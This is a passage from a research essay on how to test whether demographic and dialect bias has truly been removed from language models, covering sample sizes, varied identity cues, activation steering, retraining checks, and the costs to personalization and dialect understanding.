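Researchers should compare odds as well as percentages, since a gap in percentages can shrink just because nearly everyone gets the same advice. The samples must also be large. If a proportion $p$ of the answers recommends a doctor, the standard error of a gap between two versions of a prompt is

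$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of independent answers to each version. With $p = 0.75$, it takes 3,750 answers per version to reduce the error to 1 percentage point. The error for the change in the gap between two models is then about 1.4 points. The answers should also cover many different questions.

A test needs several kinds of cue for each group, including statements of identity, many names, schools, places and dialect. Similar changes in behavior across very different cues would suggest that the model is responding to the inferred identity, while a change with only one kind of cue would suggest that it is responding to the wording or some other association. Comparison texts in Nigerian Pidgin and in casual standard English can help separate the effect of identity from those of prestige and tone.

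Some of these cues must stay out of the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model with stated identities and 50 names. If the gap closes for those names but not for new ones, the model has learned only those specific names. If it closes for new names but not for schools or dialect, the model has learned something general about names. Closing the gap for every kind of cue would be good evidence of removal, provided the base model had a gap for those cues. Karvonen and Marks's test with colleges is a small example of this approach.

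Next, the researchers would change the model's representation of the user while keeping the message the same. They could find a direction for race using prompts in which users state their race, then shift the activations along it to a value typical of another group, with shifts along random directions for comparison. If only the race direction changes the advice, the model still uses something closely related to race. If the advice stays the same even though a probe can detect race in the activations, the model may represent race without using it. A null result for one linear direction isn't conclusive, so they should also test nonlinear edits and directions found from other cues.

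The last step is to retrain the model briefly on unrelated text, alongside a control model that never had the correction. If the gap returns quickly in the corrected model, and increases more than it does in the control, this suggests that the correction only suppressed it. If the gap stays closed, this supports removal, although longer training might still reopen it. Retraining on biased examples would be informative only if the corrected model learned the bias faster than a similar model that had never shown it.

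### What removal could cost

The same tests should include requests for which identity matters, such as questions about pregnancy, because a model that gives everyone identical answers would fail some users. Karvonen and Marks apply their edit at every token, whether or not identity matters to the request. Zhang and colleagues check for relevance, but their method may occasionally delete a detail that matters. Erasing race could also increase some biases, since Sun and colleagues reduced stereotyped answers by making a model represent race more strongly.

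Personalization of style seems easier to preserve. Zhang and colleagues first generated an answer without the user's identity, then adjusted its reading level for a high school student or someone with a PhD. Reading level differed considerably between users, but accuracy varied little. This method works when the facts should be the same for everyone. It would help less with a book recommendation, where the user wants the choice itself personalized.

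For dialect, the greatest risk is that the model becomes worse at interpreting it. Kondapally and colleagues cite work by Fleisig and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave worse responses to speakers of some English dialects, partly because of poor comprehension. Training a model to ignore the features of African American English could worsen this problem while closing the gap in how the model rates speakers. Researchers should therefore have the model restate messages such as "I be dizzy in the morning" before and after this training, and ask speakers of the dialect whether the restatements keep the meaning.
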